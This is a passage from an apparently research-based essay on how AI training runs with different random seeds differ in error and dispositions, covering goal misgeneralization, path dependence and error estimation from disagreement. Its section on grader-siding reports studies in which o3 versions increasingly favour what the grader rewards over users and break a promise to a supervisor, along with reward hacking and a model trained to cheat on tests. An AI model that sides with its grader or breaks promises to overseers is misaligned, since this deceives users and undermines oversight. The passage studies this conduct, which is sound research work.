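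The speech recognisers of Ginjala and colleagues varied more between seeds on unfamiliar recordings. Greater difficulty explains some of the increase, but most of it seems to come from the change of source. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on easy recordings from the training collection, 4.7% on hard recordings from the same collection, and 18.6% on Common Voice, a different collection. A recogniser with a decoder four times as large showed the same pattern over three seeds, with error rates that differed by 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

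Longer training may not reduce this kind of variation as it did on CIFAR-10. When Ginjala and colleagues trained for three epochs instead of one, the scatter in their main fairness measure rose by a fifth, though they compared only four seeds.

### One coin toss per run

Dispositions matter most in new situations, so the second exception covers much of the dispute. The coin-toss model also helps explain why a disposition can behave so differently from an accuracy score.

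In the earlier example, robots learn either to fetch a parcel or to go to a yellow shelf. Suppose that 30% of runs learn the shelf rule, and that the company tests each robot on 1,000 layouts with the parcel somewhere else. If each layout independently had a 30% chance of failure, the robots' scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and testing more layouts would reduce it. But a robot that goes to the yellow shelf in one layout does so in all of them. Chance determines only which rule each run learns, so each robot scores either 0 or 100, and the standard deviation is 46 points however many layouts the company tries.

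McCoy and colleagues' results look much more like the second case. Their models averaged 19% on sentences with subject and object swapped. Even if the test had contained only 100 such sentences, independent errors would have given a standard deviation of at most 4 points, and the scores of 100 models would have spanned roughly 20 points. The actual range was 66 points, which is too wide to come from luck on individual sentences.

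Real variation can also appear on familiar inputs in measures other than accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated Jordan's split-half test on certified robustness. For each picture, a program tries to prove that no change to the pixels below a set size could alter the network's answer. Ten networks trained to read handwritten digits had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one setting, the program succeeded on an average of 54.3% of pictures, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks.

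Networks that did well on one half of the digit pictures also did well on the other half, with a correlation of at least 0.966. On photographs of Mars the correlation was weaker, between 0.31 and 0.83 depending on the setting, and Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on some pictures may not do well on others. But each half contained only 50 pictures, and at most settings the networks differed by little more than chance could produce, so the test may just have been too small. Le and Cao also stopped training once a network reached a target accuracy, which reduces the variation in accuracy, and the program had five minutes per picture, so a failed proof doesn't show that the network was fragile.

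Much of the noise view still holds. Differences between seeds on an ordinary test are very weak evidence of imprecise training, and anyone who cites them should first subtract the part due to chance. Jordan's formula allows the same correction on a stress test. The figures for ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch also suggest that real differences in overall accuracy can stay below one percentage point even on unfamiliar pictures. But the view doesn't justify inferring that models have the same dispositions because they score equally on familiar cases.

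### Do language models converge?

A defender of the noise view might reply that these differences will fade as models improve. Language models that predicted text perfectly would all make the same predictions, because their probabilities would match those of the text itself. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested whether the predictions of real models converge. They compared models trained with five different seeds at each size in the PolyPythias collection, which starts at 14 million weights.

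Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the next token. If p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s, then:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)]

The sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives 60% and 40%. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits. It is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and 4,662 positions in ordinary text.

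They found four phases:

- Until about step 16, the models all gave every token a similar probability, so they differed little.
- From step 16 to step 256, they became much more alike as they learned how common each token is, while still mostly ignoring the context.
- From step 256 to about step 2,000, they moved sharply apart as they began to use context.
- After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ones mostly levelled off.

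The third phase is the surprising one, because the models grew less alike even as their predictions kept improving. They were therefore approaching the same target by different routes. The fourth phase began at about the time the models started to make good use of earlier text in a passage.

After diverging, runs of larger models became similar again faster, which gives some support to the noise view. But the largest models had only 410 million weights, and not all predictions converged equally. Predictions were most similar for common tokens and function words such as "the". They were less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare tokens they ended further apart than they had started.

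It is hard to know what a given KL divergence between two models means for their behaviour. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the divergence produced by many kinds of change, in bits per byte of text. Different seeds of the 410-million-weight model were about 0.1 apart, after the researchers excluded two seeds whose training showed sudden jumps in loss. Models before and after fine-tuning were typically 0.40 apart, so by this measure a new seed matters much less than fine-tuning. But storing a model's weights at lower precision, which is meant only to save memory, typically moved it by 0.44, slightly more than fine-tuning did.

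Rare disagreements also barely change the average, even when they are important. Suppose two models make identical predictions in 999,999 contexts out of a million and differ by 10 bits in the last one, where one model agrees to help with a crime and the other refuses. Their average divergence is 0.00001 bits. The contexts that reveal a disposition may be just as rare in ordinary text, or may not occur there at all. The average can also overstate differences, since two models could prefer different synonyms throughout and still behave alike in every way that matters.

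Models that agree perfectly on text can still behave differently after further training. McCoy and colleagues' hundred models started from the same pre-trained network, so they agreed exactly on every word before fine-tuning, but afterward they differed widely on the swapped sentences.

A more direct approach is to measure the disposition itself, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) did in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* when they fine-tuned recent language models to reason in Greek. They trained one version with three seeds, and its average benchmark scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap was about twice the sampling error they expected from the test. Yet in all three runs the typical reasoning text was entirely in Greek, which the original models had never used for reasoning. The training data specified this disposition very thoroughly, with 59,107 worked examples.

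## The view that errors shared by every run matter more

The three Greek models shared a disposition their developers wanted. Runs can also share one that nobody wanted, as if all ten warehouse robots had gone to the yellow shelf. In that case, retraining the model with a new seed does not reveal the problem.

### When the data reward the wrong rule

D'Amour and colleagues thought the familiar problem was structural failures, the kind that identically trained models share. They wrote about underspecification because they thought researchers had neglected it. A made-up numerical example shows why retraining with a new seed would not have helped the skin-lesion network that relied on doctors' ink marks.

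Suppose half the lesions in a set of photographs are cancerous and half are harmless, and the lesions themselves give no clue which is which. Doctors have drawn ink around 60% of the cancerous lesions and 10% of the harmless ones. A network that uses the ink can put the chance of cancer at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, when there is ink, and at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 31%, when there is none. A network that ignores the ink can do no better than answer 50% every time, which gives it a higher loss, so training moves every run towards using the ink. If a clinic then uses these networks on similar photographs that no doctor has marked, the network from every run puts the chance of cancer at 31%, when the true figure is 50%.

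All the runs can also share an error that the data did not force on them. A video game provides an example.

### The agents that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents (programs that choose actions) to play it on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agents' only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

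Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned it reward in training. They report that the behaviour was consistent across multiple training seeds, though they don't give the number of seeds or measure how much the results varied between them. The coin still had some effect on the agents, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent would have if the coin had been invisible.

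Every training level rewarded "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, so Langosco and colleagues call the task underspecified. Yet the runs all learned the same rule, whereas the warehouse robots split seven to three. Even when the data fit two rules equally well, then, the network design and training method can favour one so strongly that the random seed hardly matters. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the unintended rule when it is easier to learn, for example because it relies on simpler features or because the agent gets feedback on it more often.

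Their other experiments had similar results. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

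The researchers needed a special test to check the description "go right", because the coin had always been next to a wall and the agents might have learned to go to the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose the actions had trained together on the same levels and still learned different substitutes for the coin. Similarly, two runs that behave alike on one stress test might behave differently on a more detailed one.

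The shared error was easy to reduce. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reproduced the original failure and tried a different remedy. Its agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level, and afterwards they could find coins anywhere. The error was harder to reduce in the maze. Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a region in the top right corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

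### Path dependence

Path dependence, which Hubinger discussed in the talk on deceptive alignment, covers several claims, and some of them could be true without the others.

In a highly path-dependent process, a new seed or a small change to the procedure can produce a model with different dispositions. One would expect small changes of this kind if two companies each built their own version of the same design. The finished models may fall into distinct groups, like the parcel-fetching robots and the shelf-seeking ones. A run's group is determined early, and small disturbances don't change it. Someone who paused training halfway could then predict how the model would turn out, and might be able to change the outcome by intervening early. The mechanisms that form first also affect what forms later, because once a network has one way of doing a job, the gradient does little to build another.

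With low path dependence, the order in which a network learns things makes little difference. A better mechanism that appears late in training can replace earlier ones, so runs that differed halfway through end up the same. A theorist might be able to predict the result by comparing the possible finished solutions instead of following the training step by step. For instance, they could count how many components each solution needs.

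When path dependence is low, what a developer learns from testing one copy applies to the others, and a second company that follows the same recipe should get much the same model. But if the recipe produces a model that behaves well only when it expects a test, everyone who follows the recipe gets that model. Checking the model halfway through training may not help, because a later mechanism could replace the one that passed the check. High path dependence makes it harder to rely on somebody else's results, but some runs might then turn out well, and developers might be able to recognise them early.

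### Seeds and steering

Developers may be able to avoid a bad outcome even if every seed leads to it. Suppose all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts of a procedure lead to the same end state. Getting a different result by changing the seed would take about a quadrillion runs. In information theory terms, picking out an outcome that rare takes log₂(10¹⁵), or about 50 bits. A deliberate change to the procedure can supply those 50 bits at once because it doesn't rely on chance.

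Even a toy network with two layers of 500 neurons each can behave this way. The network learns a boundary between two classes of points, and training with a penalty on the total size of the weights produces a different boundary from ordinary training. If the penalty applies for only the first 100 steps or so, the network settles on a boundary that ordinary training would not have given it, and keeps that boundary through at least 5,000 more steps of ordinary training.

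Some people would not call this path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference among the runs that the ordinary procedure produces. The disagreement is partly about the term, and on either usage, the variation between seeds measures how much chance affects the result of one fixed procedure. But a developer who wants to steer the result needs to know how it responds when the procedure changes.

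In CoinRun, for example, agents trained with different seeds still ran to the right, but changing 2% of the levels sent most of them to the coin. The new levels also changed which rule earned the most reward, so this result isn't evidence that early training has a lasting effect. Some procedures whose runs vary widely may also be easy to fix with a few well-chosen examples.

However, steering requires somebody to know that the shared disposition is wrong and how to correct it. Langosco and colleagues knew both because they had deliberately put the coin in the wrong place.

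### Models that side with their grader

The right change is much harder to find when the unintended disposition scores as well as the intended one in every training task. In reinforcement learning for language models, an automated process called a grader scores the model's attempts. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model.

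Researchers call the second disposition reward-seeking. People often confuse it with reward hacking, which means getting a high score by doing something the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of each occurring without the other. A well-known game-playing boat hacked its reward by spinning in circles to collect it, but the boat wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A model is reward-seeking without hacking if it considers cheating on a programming test but solves the problem properly because it decides that the grader would probably notice.

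*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two dispositions by changing what a model believes. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Neither style is better. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader over its users. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

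To check the method, the researchers first trained models to please a known party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified that party. They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose on average as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties.

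In a test of honesty, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 attempts in each case.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version could be quite honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it expected would earn reward. The absolute levels are harder to interpret because the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. In the early version, both sets of documents brought the rate of broken promises well below its previous level.

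All these versions of o3 came from one run. Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of training and the beliefs they instilled, and their margins of error cover the chance variation in the model's attempts. They did not compare training seeds, so another run might have gone differently. One would expect a steady rise if the training tasks consistently favoured reward-seeking, but with only one run, the rise could also be due to luck.

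They also applied the method to another model, gpt-oss-120b, and to a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version, so rewarding cheating seems to teach something more general than how to cheat.

It isn't clear how widely the o3 result applies. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but that is a guess. At the least, reinforcement learning doesn't push every model towards its grader.

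### How training can favour a trait that nobody rewards

An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps explain how a trait could become more common in every run without anyone rewarding it. Let s be the amount of some trait in a model's answer, such as whether the model mentions a grader. Let w be the factor by which a training update changes the probability of that answer, so that w averages 1 over all the answers the model might give. Let Δs be any change in the trait score of the same answer. The average amount of the trait after the update is the average of w(s + Δs). Subtracting the old average gives:

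change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + average of wΔs

The covariance, Cov(w, s), is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 20% of answers have the trait, and these are right more often than the others. An update that rewards only correct answers might make answers with the trait 1.2 times as likely and the rest 0.95 times as likely. The share of answers with the trait then rises to 24%, although the reward depended only on correctness.

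*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this on patterns of activity inside a language model being trained to solve school mathematics problems, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers measured the patterns at the model's twelfth layer and updated only the layers after it, so Δs was zero and only the covariance could change the average. Over 20 training steps, the equation closely predicted how much each pattern's average changed, whether the pattern was initially correlated with success, failure or neither. The test follows one process over time and does not compare seeds.

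Still, the equation suggests why runs might move in the same direction. If several runs begin reinforcement learning from the same model, with the same tasks and reward, any trait that goes along with success has the same covariance with it in every run at the start. Luck affects which attempts each run samples, and it matters most for rare traits. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect in which a model's state before reinforcement learning strongly shapes the outcome. A behaviour that is already common appears in more attempts, so it has more chances to earn reward. This effect could make runs agree if they all start with the same strong habit, or it could magnify small differences between them.

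Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, offers a more general way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training procedures and models, which is not the same as comparing runs that differ only in random seed.

One of those pressures may come from variety in the training tasks. *Physics of RL*, a post that works through a mathematical toy model, hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see why variety might matter, suppose training consists of 10,000 updates. If they all come from one kind of task, both the skills for that task and the habit of working out what the grader rewards can benefit from every update. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, the skills specific to each kind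 get only 100 updates, but the habit can still benefit from all 10,000.

This assumes that what a model learns about pleasing the grader in one task carries over to the others. One reader of *Physics of RL* took its main lesson to be that reward-seeking wins if it transfers between tasks more readily than the separate skills can be learned. In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. Many harmless abilities also transfer well, and another comment on *Physics of RL* gives arithmetic as an example.

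More varied training cured the shared error in CoinRun, though variety could cause one here. Putting the coin in the middle of a level separates "go to the coin" from "go right", because only going to the coin earns the reward. A new kind of programming task doesn't separate "do what the user wants" from "do what the grader rewards" if its grader scores both the same. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wider range of training tasks would be enough to remove reward-seeking.

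### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes by one model

Shared errors matter less if capable systems mostly fail at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being what they call a hot mess. They split a model's error into a systematic part and a scattered part:

error = bias² + variance

Their measure of incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake on every attempt and 1 if its mistakes are purely random. They measured it on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025.

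The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were no more consistent, and sometimes less. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a step-by-step optimisation method. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

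For the language models, the variance was between repeated attempts by one model with fixed weights. Comparing retrained models could give different results. A single model's bias combines mistakes that every run would make with mistakes specific to its seed. Ten identically trained models could also be equally erratic on long tasks, which would make erratic behavior a shared fault.

Hägele and colleagues see their results as a reason to worry relatively more about rewarding the wrong thing in training, which contributes to bias, and less about a perfect optimiser with a goal of its own. But their method needs a well-defined right answer, such as a multiple-choice key or a program that passes its tests. This limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals, where a shared error would be hardest to notice.

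## What disagreement between runs proves about error

Hägele and colleagues split the error in one model's repeated attempts into a systematic part and a scattered part. The same split applies to repeated training runs, and it determines how much we can infer about error from the differences between runs alone.

### A floor with no ceiling

Let G be the outcome of a run, measured as a number, such as the percentage of layouts in which a warehouse robot fetches the parcel. G depends on the seed. Let μ be its average over all seeds, and let g* be the outcome the developer wants. The amount by which a run misses the target has two parts:

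G − g* = (G − μ) + (μ − g*)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus 2(G − μ)(μ − g*). That extra term averages zero over all seeds, because μ − g* is the same for every run and G − μ averages zero. This leaves:

mean squared miss = (μ − g*)² + Var(G)

Here (μ − g*)² is the squared systematic error, and Var(G) is the variance, which measures spread.

We can find the variance by comparing runs, without knowing g*. If G and G′ come from two independent runs, μ cancels out of G − G′ and their variances add, so Var(G) is half the average of (G − G′)².

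Suppose the target is 95% and a training procedure has five equally likely outcomes: 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90%. The runs miss by 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 points, and the squares of these misses average 500. The average outcome, 75%, is 20 points short of the target, which accounts for 400 of the 500, and the spread of the outcomes around that average accounts for the other 100.

The spread between runs sets a minimum for the typical miss (the square root of the mean squared miss), but only the limits of the scale set a maximum. Someone who saw the five scores but didn't know the target could still calculate their variance, 100, and conclude that the typical miss is at least 10 points, when it is really about 22. But they couldn't tell whether the target was 75%, which would make the mean squared miss 100, or 5%, which would make it 5,000.

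The floor also applies only if the developer wants one particular outcome. If any result above 55% would do equally well, none of the five runs has missed the target, however much they differ.

The hundred BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained are a well-known case of wide spread between runs. The table helps check how much of their shortfall from the 100% target this spread explains. It covers the five kinds of sentence pair in which the second sentence rearranges or skips words from the first and the word-overlap shortcut gives a wrong answer.

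| Kind of sentence | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Squared systematic error | Variance | Share of the miss due to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1 | 1 | 9,801 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 17 | 6,561 | 289 | 4% |
| Relative clause | 33 | 14 | 4,489 | 196 | 4% |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 18 | 3,481 | 324 | 9% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 45 | 15 | 3,025 | 225 | 7% |

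Even here, the spread between runs accounts for less than a tenth of the mean squared miss. Squaring exaggerates the imbalance, but it is still large without squaring. A developer who looked only at the spread would estimate a typical miss of at least 17 points on swapped sentences, but the actual figure was 83. On passive sentences, the estimate would be at least 1 point, and the actual figure was 99.

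### Two different answers can't both be right

A similar floor exists for questions with a single right answer. Whenever two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates and d is their disagreement rate, then:

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a fraction d of such questions, their average error rate is therefore at least d/2. For example, two models that disagree on 30% of the questions must be wrong at least 15% of the time on average. We can calculate this minimum without knowing the right answers.

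If we know the right answers, we can also calculate the minimum rate at which the two models make the same mistake. When one model gets a question wrong, the other either gives the same wrong answer or disagrees. The models disagree on a fraction d of the questions, so they share a wrong answer on at least a fraction e − d, where e is their average error rate.

The table shows both results applied to figures from D'Amour and colleagues and to the BERT models, using averages over pairs of runs. All numbers are percentages of the test set.

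| Models and test | Disagreement | Lowest possible error | Actual error | Same wrong answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet | 16.0 | 8.0 | 24.1 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 50.9 | 25.5 | 74.1 | 23.2 |
| BiT, ordinary ImageNet | 6.4 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 25.3 | 12.7 | 48.0 | 22.7 |
| BERT, ordinary test | 6.9 | 3.5 | about 16 | about 9 |

On ObjectNet, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers about half the time. Even without labels, this proves an error rate of at least 25%. The actual rate was nearly three times that minimum, and BiT's was nearly four times its own minimum. Both networks choose among many categories, so two copies of either would rarely pick the same wrong one by chance. They did so on more than a fifth of the pictures, which suggests that something common to both runs caused these errors.

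Some shared mistakes may be errors in the labels. McCoy and colleagues think this is true of a few of the 526 test examples that every BERT model got wrong. In one, the second sentence attributes a statistic to a report that the first sentence never mentions, yet the pair is labeled as entailment.

Comparing more than two runs can raise the minimum error rate that disagreement proves. When ten warehouse robots split seven to three between two destinations, 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, which proves an average error rate of at least 23%. But at most one of the destinations can be right, so at least three of the ten robots are wrong, which raises the minimum to 30%. All ten could still be wrong, since the company may have wanted the robots to go somewhere else.

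### When disagreement equals error

Disagreement between runs sets a lower limit on error, and sometimes it is also a good estimate of error. Two models that are each wrong on a share ε of the test could disagree on any share from 0 to 2ε. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that pairs of image classifiers usually disagreed on a share close to ε itself. In one experiment, networks trained on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 had an average error rate of 33.7% and an average disagreement rate of 30.7% when only the starting weights differed. When only the data order differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%.

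Across many network designs and settings, the error rate of runs trained on the same data was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate. If this relationship held generally, a developer could estimate a model's error on new data by training it twice and counting how often the two runs disagree.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, averaged over runs, disagreement equals error if the runs taken together are calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that among pictures that 80% of runs label "cat" and 20% label "dog", 80% really are cats. The same must hold for every other percentage.

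Two randomly chosen runs then disagree about such a picture with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. A single run makes a mistake if it labels a cat "dog", which has probability 0.8 × 0.2, or labels a dog "cat", which has probability 0.2 × 0.8, so its error rate is also 32%. The two rates match because in a calibrated group the correct label has the same distribution as the answer of one more run.

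It is easy to see what happens without calibration. Let q be the share of runs that answer "cat" and p the share of those pictures that really are cats. The disagreement rate is 2q(1 − q), the error rate is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, and subtracting one from the other gives:

error − disagreement = (q − p)(2q − 1)

The runs' average error rate is higher than their disagreement rate whenever a majority of runs answer "cat" and that majority exceeds the share of pictures that are cats. If every run answers "cat" and only 60% of the pictures are cats, the runs never disagree but are wrong 40% of the time. Assuming calibration therefore excludes most of the shared error that the third view describes.

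(Calibration also accounts for Jordan's formula for two-answer tasks. Each picture contributes ε(1 − ε) to Jordan's sum, which is half the rate at which runs disagree about it. If disagreement equals error overall, the variance comes to the error rate divided by 2n.)

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected that the argument is circular. A developer needs labels to check whether a group of runs is calibrated on new data, and with those labels they could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted the objection and added it to the final version of their paper, though they thought it might be safe to assume calibration on in-distribution data.

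Kirsch and Gal also showed that the proof needs only a few lines because the calibration condition is so strong. More importantly, they trained 25 copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as they included pictures on which the copies disagreed more. It was even worse on CINIC-10, which has the same categories but takes many of its pictures from ImageNet. Yet the error rate still rose almost in a straight line with the disagreement rate, so disagreement may be a useful warning sign even where the proof doesn't apply, although calibration doesn't explain why.

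The earlier table contains larger exceptions. On the ordinary ImageNet test, ResNet-50's error rate was about 1.5 times its disagreement rate. The ratio was 2.2 for BiT and 2.3 for BERT, and in each case all the copies started from one pre-trained network. Estimating error from disagreement would have understated these two models' error rates by more than half, even on familiar data.

### Estimating error on unfamiliar data

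Jiang and colleagues tried their method on networks trained on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested on the others. For pre-trained networks, disagreement roughly equalled error except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. The method therefore works for some changes of data, but someone without labels wouldn't know which.

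*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared hundreds of networks of many designs on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. On many datasets, plotting the networks' accuracy on unfamiliar pictures against their accuracy on familiar ones gives a straight line, once each percentage is converted to the corresponding point on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28). The rates at which pairs of networks agree fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so a developer can use this line as a warning that accuracy will drop on unfamiliar pictures.

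For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, for example, the agreement line is y = 0.870x − 0.239, with both axes on a probit scale. A network that gets 90% of ordinary pictures right has x = 1.28, so its predicted y is 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239, or about 0.88, which corresponds to 81% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to actual accuracies, which requires labels, gives 80%.

The relationship failed on pictures of cancer tissue and pictures from wildlife cameras. In both cases the accuracies did not lie close to a line. The agreement rates did not either, so a developer could have seen from them that the method was unreliable. Where the lines did appear, the estimates were off by no more than about two percentage points on average.

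This method is better than assuming that disagreement equals error, but later work found that it can mislead. One such case is when models are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, which is how most developers now work. *Agreement-on-the-Line* mostly used networks that had trained separately for a long time, while *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned many copies of a single pre-trained model. Copies that differed only in data order agreed too much on unfamiliar data, so the method overestimated their performance on it. Giving each copy different random starting weights in its final layer largely fixed this. For one image model, it cut the average error of the estimates from 37% to 15% of the true value.

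The amount of disagreement between runs depends on which sources of randomness a researcher varies, so low disagreement between lightly fine-tuned copies of a model is weak evidence that they are accurate.

Misleading patterns in the training data cause a more serious problem. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so a model could do well by looking at the background. The researchers then tested the models on data in which the unusual combinations were as common as the usual ones. Accuracy on the unfamiliar data, plotted against accuracy on the familiar data, followed a curve instead of a line, and estimates based on agreement were consistently too high. Presumably many of the models had learned to use the background and so made the same mistakes. The warehouse robots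 could likewise learn either the intended rule or a shortcut, so agreement is least reliable in the cases that matter most for dispositions.

Other ways of predicting accuracy without labels have not solved the problem. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods, including agreement, on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Most worked well on artificial damage such as blur, which earlier researchers had mainly tested, but they generally failed on natural changes in the data.

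There is less evidence for language models, but they also seem to share mistakes. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combined the answers of several language models and found that they agreed on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. The combined system gave its top answers an average probability of 99.1%, but only 76.9% of them were right. These models differed in more than their seed. Copies that differ only in seed have more in common, so one would expect them to share at least as many mistakes.

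Another approach is to search for disagreement deliberately instead of relying on random seeds to produce it. A method that Rosenfeld and Garg published in 2023 looks for a rival model that matches the original on familiar data but differs from it as much as possible on new data. The method uses the size of that difference to calculate an upper limit on the original model's error. Any such limit requires some assumption about the right answers, since unlabelled data are compatible with any set of answers. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) also points out that if the search doesn't find the greatest difference, the resulting limit looks low but may be false.

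### How many runs are enough

So far we have treated the spread and the disagreement rate as known, but researchers estimate them from a handful of runs, which can easily miss a bad outcome.

If a share p of runs fail in some way, the chance that n independent runs all avoid the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. We count a failure rate as ruled out if it would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time. The highest rate that n clean runs leave open is then the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this rate is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. This approximation overestimates the rate when n is very small, and the table also gives exact figures.

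| Runs with no failure | Failure rate still possible | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

A training procedure that fails almost half the time can still produce five good runs in a row. If 30% of warehouse robots wrongly learn to go to the yellow shelf, a company that trains five has a 17% chance of seeing only good ones.

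Rare failures are much harder to find. If one run in 512 turns out badly, a developer who trains five models has a 99% chance of seeing no bad run. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer would need about 1,530 runs. Training that many models is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

All hundred BERT models failed on passive sentences, so we can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of runs would do much better. A developer who tried more seeds to fix the problem would probably be wasting money.

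A few runs also give only a rough idea of the spread. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation can plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value calculated from five runs. If the five scores from the earlier example are a sample from many possible outcomes, the estimated standard deviation is 11 points, but the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 32. With 100 runs, the range narrows to 0.88 to 1.16 times the estimate. Even that range may be too narrow, because many of the distributions that Coakley and Gundersen mapped weren't bell-shaped.

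### Counting runs instead of answers

Asking each model more questions can't make up for having only a few runs. With R runs and m questions for each:

variance of the average score = (variance between runs)/R + (variance within runs)/(R × m)

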